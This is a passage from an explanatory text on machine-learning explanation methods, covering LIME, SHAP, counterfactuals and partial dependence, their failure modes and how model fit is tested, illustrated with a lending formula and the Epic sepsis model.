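Σ w(z) × [*f*(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − b₂z₂]²

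Here z is an invented person and w(z) is the weight for closeness. The usual versions also penalise large slopes. The tool outputs the slopes b₁ and b₂.

Someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the weighting includes only people almost identical to the applicant, the slopes are −4.3 for late payments and +0.5 for record length, which correctly describe the effect of small changes. If it counts everyone between 0 and 1 equally, both slopes are −1.5, so the length of her record now appears to be a disadvantage instead of an advantage, although neither she nor the model has changed.

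### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average score. SHAP is a popular software tool for estimating Shapley values.

The calculation requires a value *v*(*S*) for every set of features *S*, meaning the model's output when only those features are known. SHAP usually fixes the features in *S* at the person's own values, takes the rest from other people's records and averages the outputs. With *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

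φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all sets that leave out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The formula amounts to revealing the person's features one at a time, noting how much the average output moves when *j* appears, and averaging that movement over every possible order. In the example there are only four sets:

| Known features | Average output |
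|---|---:|
| None | −0.417 |
| Late payments | 0.260 |
| Record length | −1.017 |
| Both | 0.460 |

Adding late payments first raises the output by 0.677, and adding record length then raises it by another 0.200. In the opposite order, record length lowers the output by 0.600, and late payments then raise it by 1.477. The averages over the two orders are +1.077 for late payments and −0.200 for record length, which add up to 0.877, exactly the gap between her score and the average score.

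A longer borrowing record would raise the applicant's score at a rate of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = +0.5. If her record (x₂) rose from 0.9 to 1, she would score 0.51 and get the loan. But if she learned that her record had counted 0.2 against her, she might mistakenly decide to borrow less in future. The −0.2 is the average of her long record's effect if the lender knew nothing about her late payments (−0.6) and its effect if the lender knew that she rarely pays late (+0.2).

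The value for late payments is just as easy to misread. It is positive because paying late only 10% of the time is better than average. If she paid late 20% of the time, her score would fall to 0.04. An attribution compares a person with other people, so it is a poor guide to what that person should change.

Shapley values are nevertheless popular, with good reason, because they are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions once *v* and the baseline are fixed (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). The attributions must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, give no credit to a missing feature, and never give a feature less credit when its contribution grows.

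This requires a lot of computation because a model with *p* features has 2^*p* sets of features, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Programmers have found shortcuts for some models, such as decision trees. For other models, the software samples both the sets and the records it uses to fill in unknown features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that this sampling can produce several different explanations of the same decision.

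### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. The program looks for the closest input x′ that passes:

minimise *d*(x, x′) subject to *f*(x′) ≥ 0.5

The developer chooses the distance *d*, which could be the total change in the features. By that measure, the closest passing applicant to the one above has a late-payment share of 9.1% instead of 10%. The program could also report that she would have passed with the same payments and a record length of 0.98. Both statements are true of the model, and both changes go in the opposite direction from what she might have inferred from her Shapley values.

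The choice of distance determines which of the two she hears about. She can't undo a late payment, so she can only lower her share of late payments by making new payments on time, which would also lengthen her record. A distance that treated each feature as separately adjustable would not account for this link.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) say in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of changes for a loan applicant must contain no false positives, meaning that if she makes those changes, the output should change. A counterfactual meets this standard as long as the lender keeps the same model and threshold.

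### Scores for people who don't exist

The calculations above are exact because the formula is short and the features are unrelated. Real features are usually correlated, which causes problems for any method that combines different people's values. If a model uses age and years of employment, SHAP may use the model's score for a 22-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The training data contains few or no such people, so the score may be arbitrary, but the program gives it as much weight as any other.

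Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the damage on artificial data. They added up a model's partial dependence curves and used R² to measure how well the total reproduced the model's own outputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the average. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, R² was about 0.9 for two models built from decision trees, but only 0.54 for a neural network and 0.62 for a support vector machine, another type of smooth model. They suggest, but did not test, that smooth models produce outputs that are too high or too low far from the data, while trees can't go beyond the values they learned.

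One remedy is to fill in unknown features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the conditional version of the Shapley calculation and point out that it matches the usual version only when the features are independent. If a model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁, then knowing x₂ reveals x₁, and the conditional version splits the credit equally between them. This is a serious drawback for anyone who must give a person reasons for a decision. A lender that relied on the conditional version could give an applicant a reason that played no part in her score. The usual version gives the ignored feature zero credit, but it uses combinations of feature values that never occur.

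### Several answers about one feature

The five methods have now produced a range of results for record length in the same formula:

| Method | Result for record length |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Average score falls by 1.5 per unit |
| Permutation importance | Error rises by 0.72 |
| LIME, close neighbours only | Slope of +0.5 |
| LIME, everyone equally | Slope of −1.5 |
| Shapley value | −0.2 |
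| Counterfactual | Raise it from 0.9 to 0.98 |

The arithmetic in the table is correct, but the methods measure different things, so people who treat every result as "the importance of record length" will think the results conflict. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices about what to measure, including how to define a feature's absence and which neighbours to count. They also report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean the same order of features). When a law requires a letter to state the principal reasons for a decision, a different order can change which reasons the letter gives.

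Some of the variation comes from rerunning a tool or changing how a feature is represented, rather than from definitions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping a continuous feature into bins. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than the grouping did. With SHAP, in up to 94% of cases, the grouping changed the size of an attribution a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. SHAP's ranking of features was more stable, and the ranking would matter more than the sizes for a letter that lists reasons without numbers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own application.

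Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software stores two copies of its slopes for some models, one with the signs reversed. A programmer who picks the obvious copy reports every advantage as a disadvantage, and the output looks normal.

To test whether an explanation method is wrong, and not just different from other methods, researchers need a model whose predictions they can already explain. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained such models on photographs of similar birds. They assigned the labels at random, then altered every picture with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Any model with accuracy above 95% had to be using the alteration, so a correct explanation should have attributed its predictions almost entirely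 to the altered region. None of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP came closest, giving an average of 69% of the attribution to altered regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random explanation would have given them 40%. Image models have far more inputs than credit-scoring models, so the shortfall may be smaller for loans.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that the use of Shapley values in explainable AI provably lacks rigour. For high-stakes uses, they want to replace tools like SHAP with symbolic methods, which rank features by formal reasoning about the model.

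### What attributions can't reveal

The refused applicant's Shapley value pointed the wrong way because of an interaction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, nobody can recognise such cases from the attributions alone.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average over some baseline:

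Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(x) − E[*f*(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks.

Suppose someone wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower a person's score, and has only the attributions to go on. Call her worst-case chance of recognising a rise the specificity of her test, and her worst-case chance of recognising a fall its sensitivity. The theorem states that

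specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives her 50% for both, and no cleverer way of reading the attributions can improve on that trade-off.

Two models can give a person the same Shapley value but respond in opposite ways to a small change in her features. In a model with one feature, the Shapley value is the score minus the average score. Suppose two models both give her a score of 0.5, but near her value of the feature, one slopes upwards and the other slopes downwards. Further away, each can take whatever values bring its average to 0.3. Her attribution is then +0.2 under both models, so she can't use it to work out which one she faces. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a designer can match any attribution with any behaviour near the person, provided that the type of model is flexible enough to adjust its scores elsewhere.

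The theorem applies to neural networks because they are flexible enough, but not to linear models, so it doesn't undermine explanations of a lender's scorecard that adds a fixed number of points for each late payment. It also concerns the worst case, and a network trained on real data might behave better than one built to deceive.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They measured each feature's true effect by moving it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the network's outputs. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change, and whether they could identify which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which describe only the model's behaviour near the case being explained,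 did much better on some tabular data sets but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The Shapley value of −0.2 still correctly explains how the applicant's score came to differ from the average, under one way of dividing the credit. But using it to predict what would happen if she changed is a mistake.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a more general test of fidelity. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects together and compare the totals with the model's outputs on held-out cases. SHAP and LIME explain one person at a time, so the researchers first average the attributions across people with similar values of a feature.

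They applied the test to 13 real data sets and four types of model. The test covered partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects (ALE), a method related to partial dependence that uses only small changes close to real records. It did not cover permutation importance or counterfactuals, which don't produce effects that can be added up.

| Method | R² as given | R² after rescaling the effects |
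|---|---:|---:|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 |

LIME gains most from rescaling because its penalty on large slopes makes every effect look too small. SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on their five artificial data sets with independent features.

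An explanation that is accurate on average can still be wrong for one person. In the lender's formula, the sum of the two partial dependence curves accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, the most that any sum of single-feature effects can. But for the refused applicant, it gives −0.34 when her real score is 0.46. The missing 0.8 comes from the interaction between her few late payments and her long record. The Shapley calculation recovers her score exactly by giving half of the 0.8 to each feature, which hides that the 0.8 depends on both.

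Selbæk and Hammer also tested measures that other researchers use to judge explanations. They deliberately damaged explanations, for instance by shuffling a feature's effects so that they were matched to the wrong values, and checked whether each measure rated the original as better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, and their own measure did so 97% of the time. Infidelity rated the shuffled version as better in about two-thirds of comparisons. Complexity and sparseness usually rated the damaged explanation as better, because they give better scores to any explanation that concentrates on a few features. An organisation could therefore report good scores on an established measure for explanations that misdescribe its model.

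### Choosing the question first

Defenders of these tools accept most of this evidence but blame how people use them. Molnar and colleagues want practitioners to state in detail what they wish to learn before running any analysis, then pick a method suited to that question. Even scores for people who could not exist can be useful to an engineer studying how a model behaves on strange inputs. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs every listed change to work, with a scientist looking for new protein interactions, who can discard false leads but doesn't want to miss a real one.

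A precise question may not need an attribution. One query is enough to check whether a longer record would have helped the refused applicant. With x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, the model returns 0.51. Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a hospital's watermark might appear on an X-ray, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits questions about a few suspect features.

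The reply is convincing for developers, auditors and anyone else who can run the model as often as they like. A lender could answer thousands of such questions overnight. The applicant can't ask any unless the lender provides a way, and she has to trust that the lender has chosen the question that matters to her. In the Austrian phone-contract case, the expert's list of other people's scores would have shown CK real outputs of the agency's formula, but not for changes she chose herself.

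## Why an explanation inherits the errors of the model

Most explanation tools never compare a model with real outcomes, so an explanation reflects the model's mistakes as well as what it gets right. Measuring those mistakes requires comparing the model with the truth, so researchers often study them on artificial data they generate from a formula they chose.

The short formula from the previous section can do this job, now as the truth instead of the model:

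*f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ − 5x₁x₂

Let *f* be the average result of lending to a person, on a scale where higher is better for the lender. As before, x₁ is the share of her past payments that were late and x₂ is the length of her borrowing record. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated. Assume that the formula still holds when people change their habits. The lender knows none of this, but its data scientists fit a model, *f̂*, to records of old loans.

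### A straight line fitted to a curved truth

Suppose the data scientists choose a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed number of points per unit. With plenty of records, the best one they can find is

*f̂*(x₁, x₂) = 1.083 − 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

This model captures about 68% of the variation in the true values, and its average prediction is correct. But a linear model can't contain an interaction, so it misses that a long record is a good sign in people who pay on time and a bad sign in people who don't.

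The applicant pays late 10% of the time (x₁ = 0.1) and has a long record (x₂ = 0.9).

| | Truth | Linear model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value for the applicant | 0.460 | −0.417 |
| Shapley value, late payments | +1.077 | +0.600 |
| Shapley value, record length | −0.200 | −0.600 |
| Effect of cutting x₂ from 0.9 to 0.5 | −0.200 | +0.600 |

The explanation describes the linear model perfectly. In such a model, a Shapley value is the slope times the person's value minus the average, which gives −1.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = +0.6 and −1.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.6. Other methods now give the same direction. The partial dependence curve for record length falls by 1.5 per unit, and LIME gives a slope of −1.5 whether it is fitted to close neighbours only or to everyone equally. The methods agree because the model is linear, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right about borrowers.

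If the applicant takes the explanation as advice, she might close her oldest accounts and cut x₂ to 0.5. Her score would rise by 0.6, but the true value of lending to her would fall by 0.2. To reach the lender's threshold of 0.5, she would have to cut x₂ to 0.29. The lender would then approve her, and its average result would be 0.15, a third of what it could have had by lending to her before she closed the accounts.

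The advice is the opposite of what it should be for the most reliable payers, the one in five applicants who pay late less than 20% of the time.

### Three sources of error in a curve

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) identifies the sources of error in a partial dependence curve. The true curve is the one we would get if we could query *f* instead of *f̂*.

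Imagine that the lender repeats the whole process many times, each time collecting new loans, training a new model and drawing the curve from *n* records. At any value *v* of the feature, the average squared gap between the drawn curve and the true one is

error = bias² + variance between trainings + sampling variance

The bias is the gap that remains after averaging over all the repetitions. If the lender draws the curve from held-out records, it equals

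bias(*v*) = average over the other features of [E *f̂*(*v*, others) − *f*(*v*, others)]

where E is the average over trainings. In words, the bias of the curve is the model's own bias, averaged over the other features. The reason is that held-out records played no part in training, so an average over them is not systematically higher or lower than the model's true average. Any systematic gap must then come from the difference between the model and the truth.

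The variance between trainings measures how much the curve moves when the lender trains on different loans. It has an upper limit:

variance between trainings ≤ average over the other features of Var *f̂*(*v*, others)

The right-hand side is the model's average variance. The curve can vary less than that because retraining may raise some people's scores and lower others', and the changes partly cancel in the average.

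Sampling variance arises because the program averages over *n* people instead of everyone. It equals the variance of the model's outputs across people divided by *n*. If the lender draws the curve from a hundred times as many held-out records, it shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the other two parts don't change.

In the lender's case, the true average result for people who never pay late is 0.50, but the linear model's curve gives 0.33. Sampling typically moves the curve by about 0.04 with 100 held-out records and by about 0.004 with 10,000, but the gap of 0.17 remains. Training on more loans wouldn't close it either, because the model can only fit a straight line.

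For record length, by contrast, the linear model's curve is exactly the same as the true curve, 1/3 − 1.5x₂. At x₂ = 0.9, the model's score is 0.88 too low for someone with x₁ = 0.1 and 0.72 too high for someone with x₁ = 0.9, but these errors cancel over all applicants. The lender could correctly publish the curve as a description of its borrowers in general, but it would mislead the applicant if it put the same slope in a letter to her.

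Heiß and colleagues also ran simulations, including one in which they trained boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on data where two features had a correlation of 0.9. Even when they tuned the settings carefully, bias made up about 91% of the squared error in one feature's curve with 1,250 records, and about 96% with 10,000. These trees predicted new cases better than a linear regression did. Most of the bias probably comes from the trees' scores for unrealistic combinations of features, since curves from accumulated local effects, which stay close to real records, had a bias of 0.11 instead of 0.39.

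When the researchers chose settings that made the trees overfit, or learn noise in the training data, the variance was about sixteen times as large. Training five models on different parts of the data and averaging their curves roughly halved the variance. The theory guarantees an unbiased average only for held-out records, but in the simulations, partial dependence curves drawn from the training data were hardly more biased.

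### The model's error inside a Shapley value

For Shapley values the argument is even shorter. De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, list additivity among their properties: a player's value in two games together is the sum of her values in each. One can write the model as the truth plus an error, *f̂* = *f* + *e*, and treat the two parts as separate games:

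φⱼ(*f̂*) = φⱼ(*f*) + φⱼ(*e*)

For the applicant's late payments, this gives 0.600 = 1.077 − 0.477. For record length, it gives −0.600 = −0.200 − 0.400. The two error terms add up to −0.877, which is the model's entire error for her, because it scored her at −0.417 when the true value was 0.460. The Shapley formula divides that error between the features by the same rule it uses for the rest of the score. SHAP prints only the totals, so a reader can't tell how much of an attribution comes from the error.

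Without the penalty on large slopes, LIME's slopes add up in the same way because LIME fits them to the model's outputs by least squares.

### Explanations of noise

A linear model is too simple for the lender's borrowers, but a model can also be too flexible. Molnar and colleagues compared the two faults on data from the same formula, to which they added random noise and a third feature that had no effect. Their linear model had high error on both training and test data, and its partial dependence curves were straight where the true ones bent. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had low training error but much higher test error, and its curves were jagged. A support vector machine had low error on both, and its curves were closest to the true ones.

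The simulation with 20 features of pure noise, described in the previous section, is the extreme case. The best possible model would ignore every feature, but the trained model used many of them, as SHAP correctly showed. In the equation above, φⱼ(*f*) is zero, so each attribution consists entirely of the model's error.

The researchers measured permutation importance on test data and found no useful feature. This method compares predictions with true outcomes, and shuffling a column did not make the predictions less accurate. A lender using such a model would in effect refuse people at random, yet it could send each of them an accurate list of the factors it had scored.

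In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on only 100 cases. Nine features affected the outcome and one did not, but a single curve for the irrelevant feature could make it seem to matter. The researchers redrew the curve from ten different samples of records, then trained ten new forests on new data, to show how much the curve varied in each case. They recommend computing curves from several trained models if the aim is to learn how a feature relates to the outcome. Averaging those curves would be the wrong way to explain a refusal by one particular forest, because accidental patterns in that forest may have caused the refusal.

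### Accuracy and explanation in 81 simulated data sets

The decomposition does not give the gain in an explanation's truth for each gain in a model's accuracy. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured it on artificial data sets with a yes-or-no outcome. They varied four properties, with three levels of each, which makes 81 combinations:

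- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1)
- the number of squared terms in the true formula (0, 5 or 10)
- the number of interactions (0, 5 or 10)

They gave each explanation two scores. For the direction score, they changed one feature of one case and checked whether its Shapley value moved the same way as the true outcome. The score is the share of checks in which the directions agreed, so guessing would give about 0.5. For the strength score, they ranked the features by the average size of their Shapley values, once using the model and once using the true formula, and correlated the two rankings.

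For each data set, they trained models until they had three in each of four accuracy bands (70–75%, 75–80%, 80–85% and 85–90%). SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 per band. That is about 0.31 from the lowest band to the highest, more than half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The 0.104 is the slope of a straight line fitted to the four bands, so the gain may differ from one band to the next.

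Accuracy is also not quite the same as fit. The researchers kept the noise low in the 81 data sets, so a model with 72% accuracy had probably missed something it could have learned. But in a separate demonstration about app downloads, their boosted trees reached only about 72%, which the researchers attribute mainly to random noise in the outcome. When they reduced the noise, the same training procedure gave at least 98% accuracy. Loan defaults depend partly on illnesses and job losses that application forms don't record, so a lender can't conclude from modest accuracy alone that its model fits badly.

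Wang and colleagues also explained the most accurate model they could find for each data set. The average scores were high, and SHAP generally did better than LIME. But in the worst cases SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's direction score, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient", in part because equally accurate models can rank the features differently.

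Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data. Some of this harm was unavoidable in their design, because at a correlation of 1 one feature was an exact copy of another, and no amount of data could have revealed which of the two the true formula used. De Marchi and colleagues argue more generally that a model can have the lowest possible error and still use a feature that plays no part in the data-generating process. Any method that changes the inputs without retraining the model will then give that feature credit. They argue that one has to retrain the model without the feature and check whether it performs worse, which takes much more computing.

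Trained researchers often overlook the difference between a model and the data. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% presented explanations of a model as facts about the world, such as what makes customers leave. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

### True to the model or true to the data

An explanation can still help a developer find faults in a model that fits badly, though she needs outcome data to prove them. If she explains the linear lending model, she will see that it counts a long record against every borrower, and may find that odd. She can then check the held-out borrowers who paid late less than a fifth of the time. Among them, outcomes improve by about 0.5 per unit of record length, while the model's scores fall by 1.5.

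Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, give an example of an accurate explanation of an inaccurate model. They trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 scribes had written samples from a twelfth-century Bible, and it classified only about 60% of the test samples correctly. They then used LIME to explain why the tree had assigned one sample to the wrong scribe. LIME ranked all the features in the tree's rules for that scribe highest and correctly identified which counted for and against him. The explanation is worthless as evidence of who wrote the sample, but it would help someone repair the tree.

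LIME's R², which measures how well its slopes match the tree, was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. It averaged 0.13 for this set-up. When the researchers overwrote three features with a value far outside the data, R² rose to 0.39, even though some of the directions in the explanation were now wrong.

Researchers often discuss these purposes in terms taken from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which compares two ways of calculating Shapley values when features are correlated. The usual version, which gives credit only to features the model uses, is "true to the model", while the conditional version, which fills in only plausible values, is "true to the data". The paper argues that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

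Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the usual version for almost all purposes, because the conditional version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management, because the usual one relies on the model's outputs for cases that never occur.

The phrase "true to the data" overstates what the conditional version does, however. It accounts for correlations between features, but its numbers are still calculated from the model's predictions, not from actual outcomes. In the lender's example the two features are unrelated, so both versions give the applicant the same +0.6 and −0.6. Correcting either figure would require a better model, because switching to the conditional version would change neither.

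De Marchi and colleagues describe a case that researchers often use to defend explanations that describe only the model. A bank has an accurate model for granting loans and wants to advise customers on how to get approved. Suppose income makes people reliable borrowers, but the model uses their credit score, which closely follows income. The bank need not care about the difference, because it wants accurate predictions. This is reasonable until customers act on the advice. They may then raise their credit scores without raising their incomes, and the model will approve people it should have refused, which gives the bank its own reason to care about what makes people reliable borrowers.

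### A perfect fit without causes

The linear model example assumed that the true formula still holds when people change their habits. Even a perfect fit does not guarantee this, because the model learns which features correlate with the outcome, not what would happen if somebody changed those features.

Molnar and colleagues simulated five features and an outcome, all linked by simple linear relations, and fitted a linear model. The model had an R² of 0.943 and gave every feature a weight of about a third, positive or negative, although three of the features did not cause the outcome. A feature can help prediction because it is an effect of the outcome, or because it carries information about an unmeasured cause. For instance, visits to a debt adviser might predict default very well. A lender's model could give them the right weight for prediction, and an explanation could report that weight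 exactly, but cancelling an appointment would not make an applicant a safer borrower.

The pneumonia model in the first section had this problem. Its estimates matched the hospital records, but asthma itself did not cause the lower risk.

A partial dependence curve can be read as the average causal effect of a feature if the model performs well and the other features are a valid adjustment set. Roughly, they must account for everything that influences both the feature and the outcome, and include nothing that the feature itself changes. The lender can't check this by testing predictions on held-out records, because it depends on what causes what. Even if the adjustment set is valid, a person who changes one feature may change others. For example, a borrower who closes old accounts also reduces her available credit, which raises her debt ratio.

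Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that seemed important for restaurant survival, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

### Which purposes need a good fit

For each of the four readers from the first section, a faithful explanation of a bad model can answer some questions but not others.

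| Reader | Question | Does the answer depend on fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Did the lender use false data about me? | No |
| Applicant | What would get this lender to approve me? | No, as long as it keeps the model |
| Applicant | What would make me a safer borrower? | Yes, and on causes |
| Loan officer | Should I overrule this score? | Yes |
| Developer | What has the model learned? | No |
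| Developer | Why do our borrowers default? | Yes, and on causes |
| Court or regulator | Are these the real reasons for the refusal? | No |
| Court or regulator | Is the lender justified in using this factor? | Yes |

"A shorter record would have got you the loan" is true of the linear model and useful to an applicant who needs the money now, but she can easily mistake it for an answer to a different question. It doesn't mean that a shorter record would help her at another lender or make the loan easier for her to repay.

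A court that wants to know whether a lender's model treats two groups differently can examine the model, even if it fits badly. But suppose a researcher trains a model on a lender's past decisions to find out whether the loan officers were biased. As de Marchi and colleagues point out, such a model may not use race even though race affected the decisions, because addresses or other features carry the same information. A faithful explanation of that model could then wrongly suggest that there was no bias.

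The loan officer depends on fit the most, because she has to decide whether the score is wrong about a particular applicant. The linear model would give her a clear and faithful explanation for every applicant. But for people who pay late less than a fifth of the time and have a record longer than 0.5, the score is always too low, by an average of 0.58. She couldn't discover this from any single explanation. Someone would have to compare the model's scores with the actual results for that group.

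## How to test whether a model fits well enough

Every test of fit compares a model's predictions with what happened. A careful team starts with records it already has, because that takes little effort, and then tests the model on people and places less like those in the training data.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, shows why the later tests matter. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, built the model to warn staff of sepsis before it is obvious. The software recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if it passes a threshold.

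### Held-out records and cross-validation

The lender's data scientists can use cross-validation to choose between candidate models. They set aside 10,000 loan records and divide the other 40,000 into five parts of 8,000. They train each model on four parts and measure its error on the fifth, repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the five errors. They retrain the type of model with the lowest average on all 40,000 records and test it once on the held-out 10,000. They shouldn't use the held-out records to choose between models, because a model may score best there because of chance patterns in those records.

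The share of wrong predictions, the most obvious measure of error, is misleading when the outcome is rare. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Predicting that no patient would get sepsis would have been correct for about 93% of stays, but it would have found none of the patients who did. The model's alerts were correct for only 80% of stays, but they found some of those patients.

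Held-out records also share the archive's faults, such as the late payments that only one branch recorded carefully. A random split can make the test too easy as well. A borrower with three loans may have two in the training data and one in the test data, so the model is tested on a borrower it was trained on. The team can avoid this by putting all of a borrower's loans in the same set.

### Ranking with the AUC

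The most common measure for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a case with the outcome than to a case without it (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

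Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had predicted risks of 60% and 20%, and three who repaid had 40%, 15% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in all except the pair with 20% and 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on where the lender sets its threshold, so an AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the lender's decisions would be correct.

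The AUC uses only the order of the scores. If the lender halved all five, the AUC would still be 0.83, although a borrower with a true risk of 60% would now be scored at 30%. Users also need to know how the model performs at the threshold they intend to use. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, recommends also reporting sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model flags) and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) at that threshold.

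### Calibration

To check calibration, the lender sorts its 10,000 held-out loans by predicted risk and compares the predictions in each band with the defaults that occurred. Suppose it gets these results:

| Predicted risk | Average prediction | Loans | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Observed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 10% | 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 5% |
| 10–20% | 15% | 2,500 | 375 | 600 | 24% |
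| 20–30% | 25% | 1,500 | 375 | 510 | 34% |
| Over 30% | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 440 | 44% |

The model puts the bands in the right order, so its AUC may be acceptable. But the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, so it would approve everyone in the second band, where 24% defaulted. The lender could correct this by replacing each prediction with the observed default rate for its band. Poor ranking is harder to fix because that usually requires a different model or better data.

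Good calibration is not enough either. In this archive 1,800 of the 10,000 borrowers defaulted, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 18% would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones. Errors can also cancel within a band. If half the people with a predicted risk of 15% really have a risk of 5% and the other half have a risk of 25%, the table will not show the errors.

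### Errors in particular groups

Testing the model separately on different groups can expose errors that cancel overall. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, applied the second version of Epic's model to 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. With the alert threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the results by age were:

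| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms among other stays | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

The overall AUC of 0.86 hides the model's worse ranking of the oldest patients, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Yet the model flagged a larger share of sepsis cases in that group than in any other, because it gave older people high scores generally. Young patients with sepsis were the most likely to go without an alert. Which age group has the worst results therefore depends on whether missed cases or false alarms matter more. The figures for young patients are less certain, since only 54 of their stays involved sepsis.

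Equalising every measure across groups may be impossible, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites theorems showing that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated model can't guarantee both groups the same false positive rate.

Also, a team can check only the groups it thinks of. A standard audit by age, sex and race might well miss people with few late payments and long borrowing records, the group that the linear lending model underrated.

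### Another hospital or a later year

The next test uses data from another place or a later period. A lender with only one dataset can train a model on loans made through 2022 and test it on loans made in 2023. A hospital that buys a model can test it on its own patients.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team, which had no part in building the model, measured 0.63.

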